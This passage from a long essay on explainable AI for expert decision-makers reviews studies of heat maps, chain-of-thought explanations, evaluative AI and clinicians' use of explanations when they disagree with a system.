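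Defenders of explanations can answer that an implausible one should prompt a second look. The table supports this, since nearly half of the recommendations with implausible explanations are wrong, compared with 31% of all those the physician disagrees with. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* cites a well-known case from outside medicine, in which explanations revealed that an image classifier was using irrelevant details to tell huskies from wolves. But on the table's numbers, only a fifth of the wrong recommendations would come with an implausible explanation to warn the physician.

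The figures of 90% and 80% are made up, but Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured something similar. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. The researchers measured each heat map's plausibility by how strongly it concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image.

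Given a random correct flag and a random false alarm, a useless measure ranks the correct flag higher 50% of the time. For one of the networks, the heat map's concentration on the chest ranked it higher 48% of the time at the original hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The network's own confidence ranked it higher between 61% and 69% of the time. Adding the heat-map measure to a detector based on confidence never helped by more than about one percentage point. In Hanoi it made this network's detector worse, because the link between concentration and correctness had reversed between hospitals. Although the measure is crude and a radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a lung, the result is discouraging for any hospital that hopes heat maps will reveal errors.

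These heat maps did depend on what the networks had learned. When Chapagai and colleagues reset the final layer to random values, the maps changed almost completely. So a heat map can pass a basic test of faithfulness and still fail to reveal errors. They also explain why this happens in one common type of network. The network scores each region of the image and averages those scores to get its answer, and this kind of heat map displays the regional scores. Because the map shows the same scores that produced the answer, it can't serve as independent evidence that the answer is right.

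### What the expert already knows

An explanation might be faithful and plausible and still add nothing. Like the loan analyst, a physician who reads a feature attribution has to work out for herself why each input matters. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this an "interpretability gap" and warns that clinicians may wrongly assume that the system relies on the features they would have used themselves. If the physician has already seen a raised lactate result and knows what it means, she checks the recommendation using her own training, and reading the explanation takes time without helping her.

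Experts are often better than the system at finding the relevant part of an image. Chapagai and colleagues found that on a set of Stanford X-rays, radiologists who marked a finding placed their point inside the correct area 89% of the time, compared with 58% for the brightest point on the better network's heat map. Surgeons interviewed for *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained that heat maps highlighted the most obvious structures rather than the transitional areas where surgery is most dangerous. One said that a heat map showed where the system was looking but did not help with decisions.

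An expert needs an explanation even less when she can check the output directly. A cardiologist can see whether software has traced the edge of a heart chamber correctly, and *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* accepts that she doesn't need to understand the network that traced it. The guide calls for much more intelligibility when a system offers a diagnosis or a prognosis. That seems reasonable, but even with an explanation, the emergency physician can't see what the man's condition will be in two days.

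It is easy to overestimate how long explanations take to read. If each takes 30 seconds, a clinician who sees 40 patients in a shift would need 20 minutes to read one for every patient. She would need only five minutes if she read them just for the ten or so cases where she disagrees with the system.

The main reply to the redundancy argument is that experts overlook things. A physician may have missed a laboratory result in a long record, and a radiologist may have missed a nodule behind the heart. A recommendation without an explanation would also prompt them to look again, so the explanation helps mainly by narrowing the search. It can do that reasonably well. When the better network had correctly flagged a finding at Stanford, the brightest point of its heat map fell inside the finding 69% of the time. The redundancy argument is therefore strongest when the expert has already examined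 everything the system used, and much weaker when she is still searching a crowded image or a long record.

### Reasons that read like thought

Lack and colleagues go further and argue that written reasons can do harm. They object to showing users a language model's *chain of thought*, the text it generates before its final answer, as an explanation. They don't object to generating this text to make answers more accurate, which it often does. Users may not even see the full text, since many products display a summary written by a smaller model or a label such as "evaluating".

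They argue that when a model seems to consider one diagnosis, reconsider the evidence and settle on another, the text resembles a person thinking, so readers start to treat the model as something that reasons. This alone doesn't make readers defer, since people often ignore advice from other people. But computers also have a reputation for precision and objectivity, and someone who credits a model with both human understanding and a machine's accuracy may come to see it as an authority.

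Lack and colleagues follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski in defining an authority as a source that one reasonably expects to reach a more accurate conclusion than one would reach alone. On a stricter version, the authority's judgement replaces one's own weighing of the evidence. A physician who treats the system's high risk rating as an authority in this strict sense will put aside her own examination of the patient, rather than weigh the rating against it as further evidence. Lack and colleagues also worry that she may generalise too far, for instance by trusting a model on rare lung diseases because it is good at detecting pneumonia.

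Proponents of this view conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models to explain their recommendations to users, and that training in the use of AI should warn against it. For medicine, they borrow an argument from the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because clinical studies show which patients benefit, and they could accept AI systems on the same basis. Ideally, doctors would also know in which kinds of cases a system tends to be wrong.

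The evidence for this chain of effects is weaker than the recommendation implies. Lack and colleagues say that chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference, and they describe the evidence from general use as largely anecdotal. They cite trials in which explanations increased clinicians' reliance on AI advice without making them better at spotting errors. They also cite a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". But most of this work concerns explanations other than chain of thought, and they also cite evidence that experienced physicians resist wrong advice better than lay people do.

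The comparison with drugs is also limited because a clinical study can show that patients do better when physicians use a system, or that the system makes more mistakes with elderly patients, but not whether it is wrong about the man with the fever and cough. Withholding the reasons would also hide some errors that a physician could easily catch. Suppose the model's reasons mention his history of heart failure, but the physician has just asked him about it and learned that it was his father who had heart failure. If the screen showed only "high risk, 82%", she could not tell that the model had confused the two.

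## The view that experts need evidence to check and parts to accept or reject

On a third view of explanations, experts who disagree with a system want material they can use to check its answer themselves. For example, a physician can notice that a model has confused a patient with his father if the explanation includes a statement she can compare with what the patient told her, even if she doesn't know how the model works.

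On this view, experts can also accept only part of a recommendation. A physician might agree that a patient needs fluids but give half the recommended dose, and withhold the second recommended drug to see how the patient responds.

### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) described this behaviour among 24 intensive-care clinicians at a large American hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors on a unit. The others were fellows (doctors in specialist training) and advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions.

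The clinicians used a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups by vital signs, laboratory results and other data. For each group, it uses past records to estimate which of 25 dose combinations gives the best chance of survival over the following days. It makes a new recommendation every four hours.

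Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from hospital records. The screen charted the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and treatments since admission. For the first patient, the clinicians saw no AI output. For the second, they also saw a recommendation in plain text. For the third, they saw the text and a feature attribution showing the five measurements that had most influenced the patient's grouping. For the fourth, they saw the text and a bar chart that ranked five possible treatments by the system's score, coloured to show how often past clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the system recommended something other than the most common choice.

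Clinicians rated the system 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature-attribution bar chart than with text alone, and said it boosted their confidence more. But they chose the same treatment as the system about 42% of the time with either display, compared with 33% when they couldn't see its recommendation. They also rated cases with the bar chart about one point harder than cases without AI.

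Counting only full agreement misses part of the system's influence, so the researchers used the transcripts to sort the clinicians into four groups. Their counts imply the following split of the 72 decisions made with AI.

| Group | Clinicians | No visible influence | Took part of the recommendation | Took all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
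| Consider (all or nothing) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 45 | 15 | 12 |

Half of the clinicians negotiated at some point, but they accepted only part of a recommendation in about a fifth of all decisions. The system had no visible influence on most decisions. Seniority didn't explain the differences between clinicians. Both clinicians in the "trust" group were attending physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored the system.

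One attending physician first wanted to restart vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was low and falling. The system recommended fluids, and the bar chart showed that "very few people would have gone back on pressors" in similar cases. The physician then considered the patient again, reasoned that with such low pressure she needed "something modestly aggressive", and decided that fluids were a reasonable choice.

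The physician checked the plan against other clinicians' habits and against the patient's condition. The first check is weaker because the developers built the system to improve on those habits. Another attending physician was "highly suspect of what other people do".

A third attending physician agreed in principle to a small dose of vasopressor but planned to give fluids first and add the drug if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. The physician would use the patient's response to test whether she needed the rest of the recommended treatment.

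The feature attribution chart was less helpful. One physician couldn't see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, should favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the system's recommendation. The chart could not have answered this question because it showed how the system had grouped the patient, not why it recommended one treatment over another for that group. The study is therefore a poor test of what a better feature attribution could do.

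Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would "walk into the room, do a leg raise, do a ultrasound". Raising a patient's legs sends blood back to the heart, which helps show whether more fluid would help. The system had no access to this evidence, so the evidence would have been an independent check.

Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. That is plausible, but nobody knows which treatments were best for these patients, so the study can't show that negotiators made better decisions. Accepting only part of a recommendation is also risky because the system scores each combination of doses as a whole. A high score for fluids with a vasopressor is only weak evidence about fluids alone.

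The same group's follow-up, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, looks more closely at which information clinicians use. In one part, 25 fellows treated four complex sepsis cases, three of them with AI. A list of the features that a patient shared with similar patients did not visibly influence any of the fellows, but a list of unusual features did. For one woman, the second list flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids, but her notes described a recent heart scan that found no such disease. The flag prompted four of the five fellows who saw it to look further, and they went against it after concluding that she could tolerate more fluid.

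Rejecting advice could also help fellows think through a case. One fellow disagreed with a recommendation against vasopressors and, while working out why the patient needed them, came up with a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease. In complex cases, fellows most wanted what one called "true data", such as outcomes in an identifiable group of similar patients. The researchers did not measure whether any of this improved treatment.

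### Comparing an X-ray with confirmed examples

A radiologist often has only the image and can't examine the patient. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that shows the system's diagnosis beside four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of it. If the system diagnoses a collapsed lung, the reader sees four X-rays of collapsed lungs and looks for the same signs in her patient's image. The two "factors" are the system's retrieval of correct images and the reader's comparison of them with the case.

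These images only need to share the diagnosis the system proposed, unlike the images in a similar-case explanation. They are good examples of a collapsed lung however the system reached its answer, so the reader can use them even without a faithful account of its reasoning.

In the study, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. They saw three X-rays with the confirmed examples, three with a heat map they could open, three with only the system's diagnosis, and three without AI. The system was right about two-thirds of the time.

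| Display | Physicians' accuracy when the system was right | Physicians' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

When the system was right, seeing its diagnosis helped physicians a great deal. The examples added five points, which could easily be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points. When the system was wrong, physicians did no better with the examples than with the diagnosis alone. Weighting the two columns by how often the system was right gives an overall accuracy of about 55% with the examples, well below the system's own 67%.

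This doesn't prove that the comparison failed. With 14 options, a physician might see that her patient's X-ray looks nothing like the four examples, reject the system's diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. Her answer would count as wrong in the accuracy figures even though she had caught the system's error. Physicians also gave no answer before seeing the system's recommendation, so nobody can calculate how often they switched to right and wrong recommendations.

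The results by experience are even less certain. When the system was right, physicians with up to ten years in practice were right about 70% of the time with the examples, and those with more experience about 65%. Radiologists were right 65% of the time with the examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the heat map, while other physicians did about equally well with examples and heat maps. But for each display, the radiologists saw only about 50 X-rays that the system got right, so a gap of five points is two or three answers. The examples also seemed to help when physicians had little confidence in their answer. In those cases, physicians were right about 30% of the time with the examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the heat map.

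### Evidence for and against the expert's own answer

All four examples illustrate the system's diagnosis, so a radiologist who instead suspects fluid around the lung gets no examples of fluid. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed that the expert should choose which answers to examine, and that the system should give evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any. Miller calls this "evaluative AI", or hypothesis-driven decision support.

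Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the points for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster. That is weak evidence of what people would choose at work, and Miller cites experiments in which people disliked the designs that made them think hardest, even though those designs reduced over-reliance.

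Research on how experts decide offers a better argument. Experts tend to think of a few likely answers quickly and then test them. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. A recommendation with reasons in its favour doesn't help with that search. It also means the expert has to assess the system's reasoning as well as the patient.

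In Miller's main example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, and the tool highlights the three most plausible. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then check the evidence for and against melanoma in the same way. A contrastive explanation would also compare diagnoses, but only to justify the system's choice. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

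To build such a tool, developers need a measure of how strongly each finding supports an answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the "weight of evidence". For an answer h and a finding x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

The weight is positive if the finding is more common when the answer is true, negative if it is less common, and zero if it is equally common either way. In the previous section's example, a physician suspects a heart attack in a man with chest pain who has a torn aorta. If these are the only two possibilities, and a difference in blood pressure between the arms occurs in 4% of heart attacks and 32% of tears, the weight of that difference for a heart attack is log(0.04/0.32), or about −2.1 with natural logarithms. If the odds were 20 to 1 in favour of a heart attack, this finding would lower them to 2.5 to 1. Sweating, if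 equally common in both conditions, has a weight of zero. The explanation in that example cited the sweating but omitted the blood pressure difference, which a list of evidence for and against a heart attack would put near the top.

### Tests of the proposal

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The system was wrong on half of them. One group saw the system's recommendation and the evidence behind it, and another saw the evidence for and against each price level but no recommendation. The group without the recommendation gave the system's answer less often than the other group, both when it was wrong (53% of the time, compared with 74%) and when it was right (76%, compared with 82%). Their probability estimates were slightly more accurate overall.

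Removing the recommendation is worthwhile when the system is wrong half the time, but becomes less so as the system improves. It lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on the houses the system got right, and could raise it by at most 20.6 points on the others. If the same rates held for other systems, accuracy would fall whenever the system was right more than about 76% of the time. With the emergency physician's system, which is right in 90% of cases, accuracy would fall by about four points or more.

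*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a test where people reported illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act with help from a language model. When the model was right, people were right 82% of the time when shown evidence for and against, and 87% of the time when shown a conventional explanation. When the model was wrong, the evidence significantly reduced the damage to their accuracy, but people still removed too much if the model had applied the law too broadly.

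In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 lay participants to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Advice came from a simulated system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they answered yes. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people with no AI.

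The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", isn't necessarily harmful. Unaided participants were very reluctant to answer yes, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. In a hospital, a lower threshold for suspecting sepsis would mean more false alarms, but the reduction in missed cases could justify them. Participants who knew more about the task shifted as much as the others, though none took part as professionals.

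Evidence from professionals is more limited. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team whose system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Technical explanations of the model did not satisfy the clinicians. They came to trust it when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. But only three clinicians and nine infants took part. The clinicians also saw each prediction after deciding on treatment, so the study can't show that the comparison improved any decision.

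### Does the expert have time to check?

Checking evidence can take extra time, though the measurements vary. Le and colleagues found no difference in time between their groups. In Benk and Miller's study, people took 49 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence themselves and 29 seconds with a bare recommendation. The median time to report illegal content rose from 204 to 236 seconds. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool that let nine senior clinicians move between a patient's past trends and current data to inspect a risk prediction. They averaged 132 seconds with the tool and 114 without it, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group.

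Miller partly accepts the objection and recommends the approach for important decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time to explore options, which excludes much emergency work.

Removing the recommendation also makes it harder for a physician to know when to check. If she sees recommendations, she can check only the 26% of cases in which she and the system disagree. Without them, she has to ask for evidence either in every case or only when she feels unsure. If she asks only when she feels unsure, she will miss the cases in which she is confident and wrong.

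Accepting part of a recommendation can give an expert time to gather more evidence. The emergency physician could observe the man for a few hours and repeat the lactate test before deciding whether to admit or discharge him. Intensive-care clinicians often work this way. One said in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". The approach suits treatments that act quickly and that a doctor can stop, such as small amounts of fluid, but it doesn't help a surgeon decide whether to operate.

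### Who chooses the evidence?

A system that recommends nothing still selects what the expert sees. If the correct diagnosis for a skin lesion is one of the four that Miller's tool does not highlight, the doctor may never ask about it. Mentioning an option can also steer people. In one case in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 12 of the 19 fellows whose screens mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI.

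The evidence comes from the same model as the recommendation, so it can also be wrong in the same way. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence supported a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high. Adding up the weights can also mislead if the model treats related findings as independent. Fever and a fast pulse, for example, often occur together, so counting both in full exaggerates the case for an infection.

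Experts have some protection against this that lay people lack. Le and colleagues suggest that a clinician should ignore dense hair in a skin image even if the model gives it a large weight. But she can only discount a finding she recognises as irrelevant, and doing so doesn't help when the system has left out evidence.

Evidence from outside the system is safer. One intensive-care clinician in Sivaraman and colleagues' study expected to find at the bedside "one piece or two pieces of reliable, better quality data" than the algorithm had. A faithful explanation could still help a clinician choose what to check. If the high risk score depends mainly on lactate, the emergency physician knows to repeat that test.

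## Do experts consult explanations mainly when they disagree?

Consulting explanations "mainly" when she disagrees can mean that an expert is more likely to open one after a disagreement than after an agreement, or that most of the explanations she opens follow disagreements. The emergency physician disagrees with her system in only 26 of 100 cases, so she could be more likely to open an explanation after a disagreement and still open most of them after agreements.

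| How the physician uses explanations | Opens after disagreeing | Opens after agreeing | Opened per 100 cases | Share opened in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when she disagrees | 100% | 0% | 26 | 100% |
| More often when she disagrees | 60% | 25% | 34 | 46% |
| Without regard to disagreement | 30% | 30% | 30 | 26% |

In the middle row, she is 2.4 times as likely to open an explanation when she disagrees with the system, yet more than half of the explanations she opens are for cases where they agree. Because she agrees with the system in 74% of cases and disagrees in 26%, she would have to be almost three times as likely to open an explanation when she disagrees before most of those she opened concerned disagreements. The view that explanations settle disagreements requires only that she open them more often when she disagrees. But a hospital considering hiding explanations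 when users agree with the system would also want to know how many people read them in those cases.

To find out whether experts consult explanations mainly when they disagree, researchers need to record each expert's initial answer and which explanations she then opens. Many have instead asked experts what they would do, counted requests for explanations without recording who disagreed with the system, or tracked where people looked.

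### What experts say they would do

The clearest description of the pattern comes from an HIV clinic in South Carolina. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff members a prototype that rates a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. One participant said that if the system rated a patient high risk but their own feeling was moderate or low, "I might click on it" to find out why. They doubted that they would click if the rating matched their feeling.

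Wu and colleagues conclude that participants mostly wanted explanations when a prediction diverged from their own clinical knowledge, but they quote only one remark that describes this pattern. That remark was also hypothetical, because the prototype was a static mock-up with three example patients and nobody had to decide whether to trust a live prediction about their own patient. The researchers had set the risk levels (low, medium and high) in advance and told participants so. The participant who made the remark also seems to have had limited interest in explanations in general, and was "not so interested in the nitty gritty" of how much weight each factor got.

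Other participants wanted explanations of predictions they already accepted. One said that lack of transport would be the first problem to fix if it accounted for half of a patient's risk. Another imagined a patient with a 67% risk of failure, partly because of homelessness, and said they would ask a social worker about housing. An explanation can help experts decide where to start, but a feature attribution describes the model's calculation and can't show how much a home would lower the risk.

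The staff often asked for things that had little to do with the model's reasoning. They looked first for the numbers they use every day, the viral load (the amount of HIV in the blood) and the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells HIV attacks). They also wanted to know how old the data were. The timeline numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant asked for the date of an entry about injection drug use. Staff wanted next steps too. One clinician, who could already judge the risk from the viral load, said, "I need something to intervene on."

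The 16 participants were experts in different parts of HIV care, including physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacists, social workers, a counsellor and a case manager. Ten had more than five years' experience in their role. The prototype's explanation was a feature attribution with unformatted labels, which may have made it less appealing to some participants.

Critical-care clinicians in Australia talked more about how hard the case was. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses, half of them with more than 20 years' experience. Six said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition or the decision is. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when a system suggests moving a patient to another bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that could be confused with chronic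 lung disease.

Two doctors described how they would use an explanation when they disagreed with the tool. One would want to know what in the patient's profile had led it to such a different conclusion. The other, a senior doctor, would "have to rethink" if the explanation was plausible. Rahman and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians may look at explanations mainly when the output differs from what they expected or offers something new.

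Rahman and colleagues' interviews could not test whether experts consult explanations mainly when they disagree with a system. The researchers showed clinicians two patients whose deterioration a system had correctly predicted. They varied only the explanations, which came from two methods that ranked the patient's vital signs differently. This mismatch did not much trouble the clinicians as long as the prediction was right. None of them had used an AI-driven decision tool at work. Rahman and colleagues leave cases where the prediction conflicts with the clinician's own reasoning to future research.

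A surprised clinician can also check the patient instead of reading the explanation. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was going on with the patient. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt a review of the patient or that they would weigh it with other facts about them. If the emergency physician goes back to the bedside after a surprising risk score, she may be checking the system thoroughly without opening the explanation.

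Difficulty and disagreement are also hard to separate. Experts probably disagree with a system more often in hard cases, so someone who reads explanations only because a case is hard might appear to read them because of disagreement. Researchers could separate the two by including easy cases with surprising recommendations and hard cases in which the system confirms the expert's answer. They would also have to account for experts who are too unsure to have an answer of their own. A physician who can't decide between pneumonia and heart failure may want the system's reasons even though she doesn't disagree with its recommendation.

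### What they request

Users' requests for explanations are better evidence than their statements because a user has to act to get an explanation. Mao and Benbasat asked people to think aloud while using a financial analysis system to find out why they requested explanations. People requested them when something in the system's output looked anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. Professionals and novices differed in how much they used explanations and in how they used them.

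Some of these anomalies are not disagreements. A financial analyst with no conflicting answer of her own might still ask for an explanation because the system relies on a ratio she has never used, or because it rates a company's profits as strong and then forecasts a loss.

*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) describes a similar experiment, in which unfamiliar ideas prompted requests for explanations. Mao had 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students analyse a company's finances with a system's help, logged their requests and asked them to think aloud. One version of the system used hypertext links to give access to "deep" explanations, which supplied background knowledge about finance, while the other used ordinary text. Both professionals and students asked for more deep explanations when they had the links. Their comments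 indicated that these explanations helped them understand the system's advice, especially when it involved concepts they didn't know.

In the group with links, people asked for only about 37% of the deep explanations while making a judgement. They asked for the rest apart from any particular judgement, so most of these requests can hardly have been attempts to settle a disagreement about the company. However, the figure covers professionals and students together, and students may have done more of the background reading. Professionals asked for a much larger share of "How" explanations, which describe how the system reached a conclusion, than students did. Both someone checking a result and someone merely curious about the method would want that kind.

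The most direct evidence on disagreement comes from Dhaliwal's *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993), in which 80 novices and experts used a system for financial analysis. They used the most explanations when they agreed with the system moderately, and the fewest when they agreed with it very much or very little. If people consulted explanations to settle disagreements, they should have used more of them the less they agreed.

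People who agree with the system understandably read little of its explanations. Those who strongly disagree may also read little because they have stopped taking the system seriously. For example, an analyst who thinks a company is in slightly poor health may wonder what she has missed if the system calls it fairly healthy. But if the system gives its highest rating to a company she believes is about to go bankrupt, she may decide the system is broken and ignore the explanation. That saves time when the system is wrong. If she has overlooked a large cash injection, however, she ignores an explanation that could correct her worst mistake.

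The curve is a correlation, so it may have other causes. Reading an explanation can change how much someone agrees with a system, and a user who has lost patience with a system may agree with it less and also read fewer explanations. The curve also combines novices and experts. Still, Dhaliwal found that expertise did not affect the proportion of explanations people used, only the types they chose, so the experts were not simply ignoring them.

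Dhaliwal also found that people used feedback explanations, which come after the system's conclusion, significantly more than feedforward ones, which come before it. This fits the idea that people ask for explanations when a conclusion surprises them, since they can't be surprised by one they haven't seen. But people may just find a conclusion more interesting than general guidance about how to reach one.

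How often people ask for explanations also depends on how easy it is to ask. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to call up, and concluded that even a single keystroke may affect whether someone views an explanation. Gregor and Benbasat's point about effort therefore applies even when the effort is very small. An expert who doesn't click may still be mildly interested, and might have read the explanation if it had appeared automatically.

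All these experiments took place in the 1990s, and the three on financial analysis tested systems that reasoned from stored expert knowledge. Logs from systems now in daily use could show whether the pattern still holds, but only if the software also recorded what each user thought before seeing the system's output. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites one such system, which drew up shift plans for 156 nurses and explained its predictions of their workload. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied, but nurses who liked the system may have been more willing to read them. The result also doesn't show whether nurses read more when they disagreed.

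### Where they look

Eye-tracking can detect reading that logs don't record. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 19 intensive-care physicians glasses that recorded where they looked in a simulated hospital room. The physicians had between two months and 14 years of intensive-care experience, with an average of 3.6 years, so some were far from expert.

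Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and told a nurse, played by one of the researchers, how much fluid and vasopressor to give over the next hour. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the physician could keep or change the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations, making four of the six safe and two dangerously high or low.

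The screen also showed four explanations at once: how much better the system rated its recommendation than the alternatives, how the new doses would change the patient's short-term risk of death, which five inputs mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the system.

The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. They recorded an average of 962 on the whole screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 and 75, respectively, a difference that might be due to chance. If these are averages for each of the four explanations, the explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, so most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself.

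Physicians may still consult explanations when advice looks dangerous. Fixations on the explanations were 25% higher with unsafe advice, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference. They also showed the same explanations for each patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A physician who wanted to know why the system recommended an absurd dose would have found no explanation specific to that dose, and so had little reason to keep reading.

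The study also gives a reason for caution about interviews, because what experts say about explanations is a poor guide to what they look at. Afterwards the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. They gave the past cases only 1.4, yet looked at them about six times as much as their size would predict by chance, more than any other explanation. The past cases contained a lot of text, so the physicians may have needed longer to read them, which makes gaze an imperfect measure of interest.

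Rollwagen and colleagues tracked the eyes of 16 hospital staff as they reviewed a shift plan for a ward of 22 fictional nurses. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, whose jobs include planning shifts, and four were registered nurses. The system suggested six changes, such as giving someone a day off instead of an early shift, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with a brief reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without reasons.

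| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions and any explanations (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted out of six (mean) | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Participants gave a larger share of their attention to the suggestions, and a smaller share to the plan, when the suggestions came with reasons. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reassured people, who relied on them instead of checking the plan themselves. This would be worrying, because people need to see in the plan how many nurses are working to tell whether a reason like "reduction of overstaffing" is correct.

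But the result could be partly due to the explanations adding text to one part of the screen, since more time there means a smaller share everywhere else. Average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the study gives no reliable evidence that absolute viewing times changed. Participants also didn't accept noticeably more suggestions. Three of them missed the explanations, which were visible without opening anything.

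The scheduling study also can't show whether people looked at the reasons because they disagreed. Participants had not drawn up the plan and did not propose their own changes before they saw the system's. A rough test would compare how long they looked at the reasons for suggestions they declined with how long they looked at the reasons for suggestions they accepted. This test would still miss people who disagreed at first and were then persuaded.

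### Do these results conflict?

The HIV clinician expected to open an explanation after a disagreement, while the intensive-care physicians did not clearly look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe. The same person could behave both ways, because the clinician would have to click to open an explanation, and so decide it was worth the trouble before seeing it, whereas the physicians had four explanations in front of them for every patient. Someone who would never click when she agrees may still glance at text that is already on the screen, which would reduce the difference between how often she looks at explanations when she agrees and when she disagrees.

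A physician may also think an unsafe dose is reasonable, or object to a safe one because she would have given less. Comparing safe with unsafe advice therefore mixes agreement and disagreement in both groups. Before seeing any advice, the physicians chose fluid doses that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour, so many of them must have disagreed with safe recommendations too. Their final fluid doses were about as far from the safe recommendations (171 ml an hour) as from the unsafe ones (155 ml an hour). Their final vasopressor doses, however, were more than seven times as far from the unsafe recommendations as from the safe ones.

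The size of the disagreement may also matter. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe advice extreme, which would put many physicians at the end of Dhaliwal's curve where people hardly agree with the system and rarely use explanations. The HIV clinician imagined a milder case, a high rating for a patient who seemed to be at moderate or low risk. If the curve holds in medicine, explanations get the most attention when a recommendation is surprising but still believable. This is a conjecture based on a 1993 financial experiment and a small simulation, but it fits both better than the idea that people read explanations more as their disagreement grows.

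Experts probably consult explanations in some disagreements, but the evidence does not show that disagreement is their main reason. They also consult them to understand unfamiliar concepts, get help with hard cases and decide what to do about a risk they already accept. The claim that experts turn to explanations when they disagree is weakest for the sharpest disagreements, where an expert may dismiss the system without reading its explanation.

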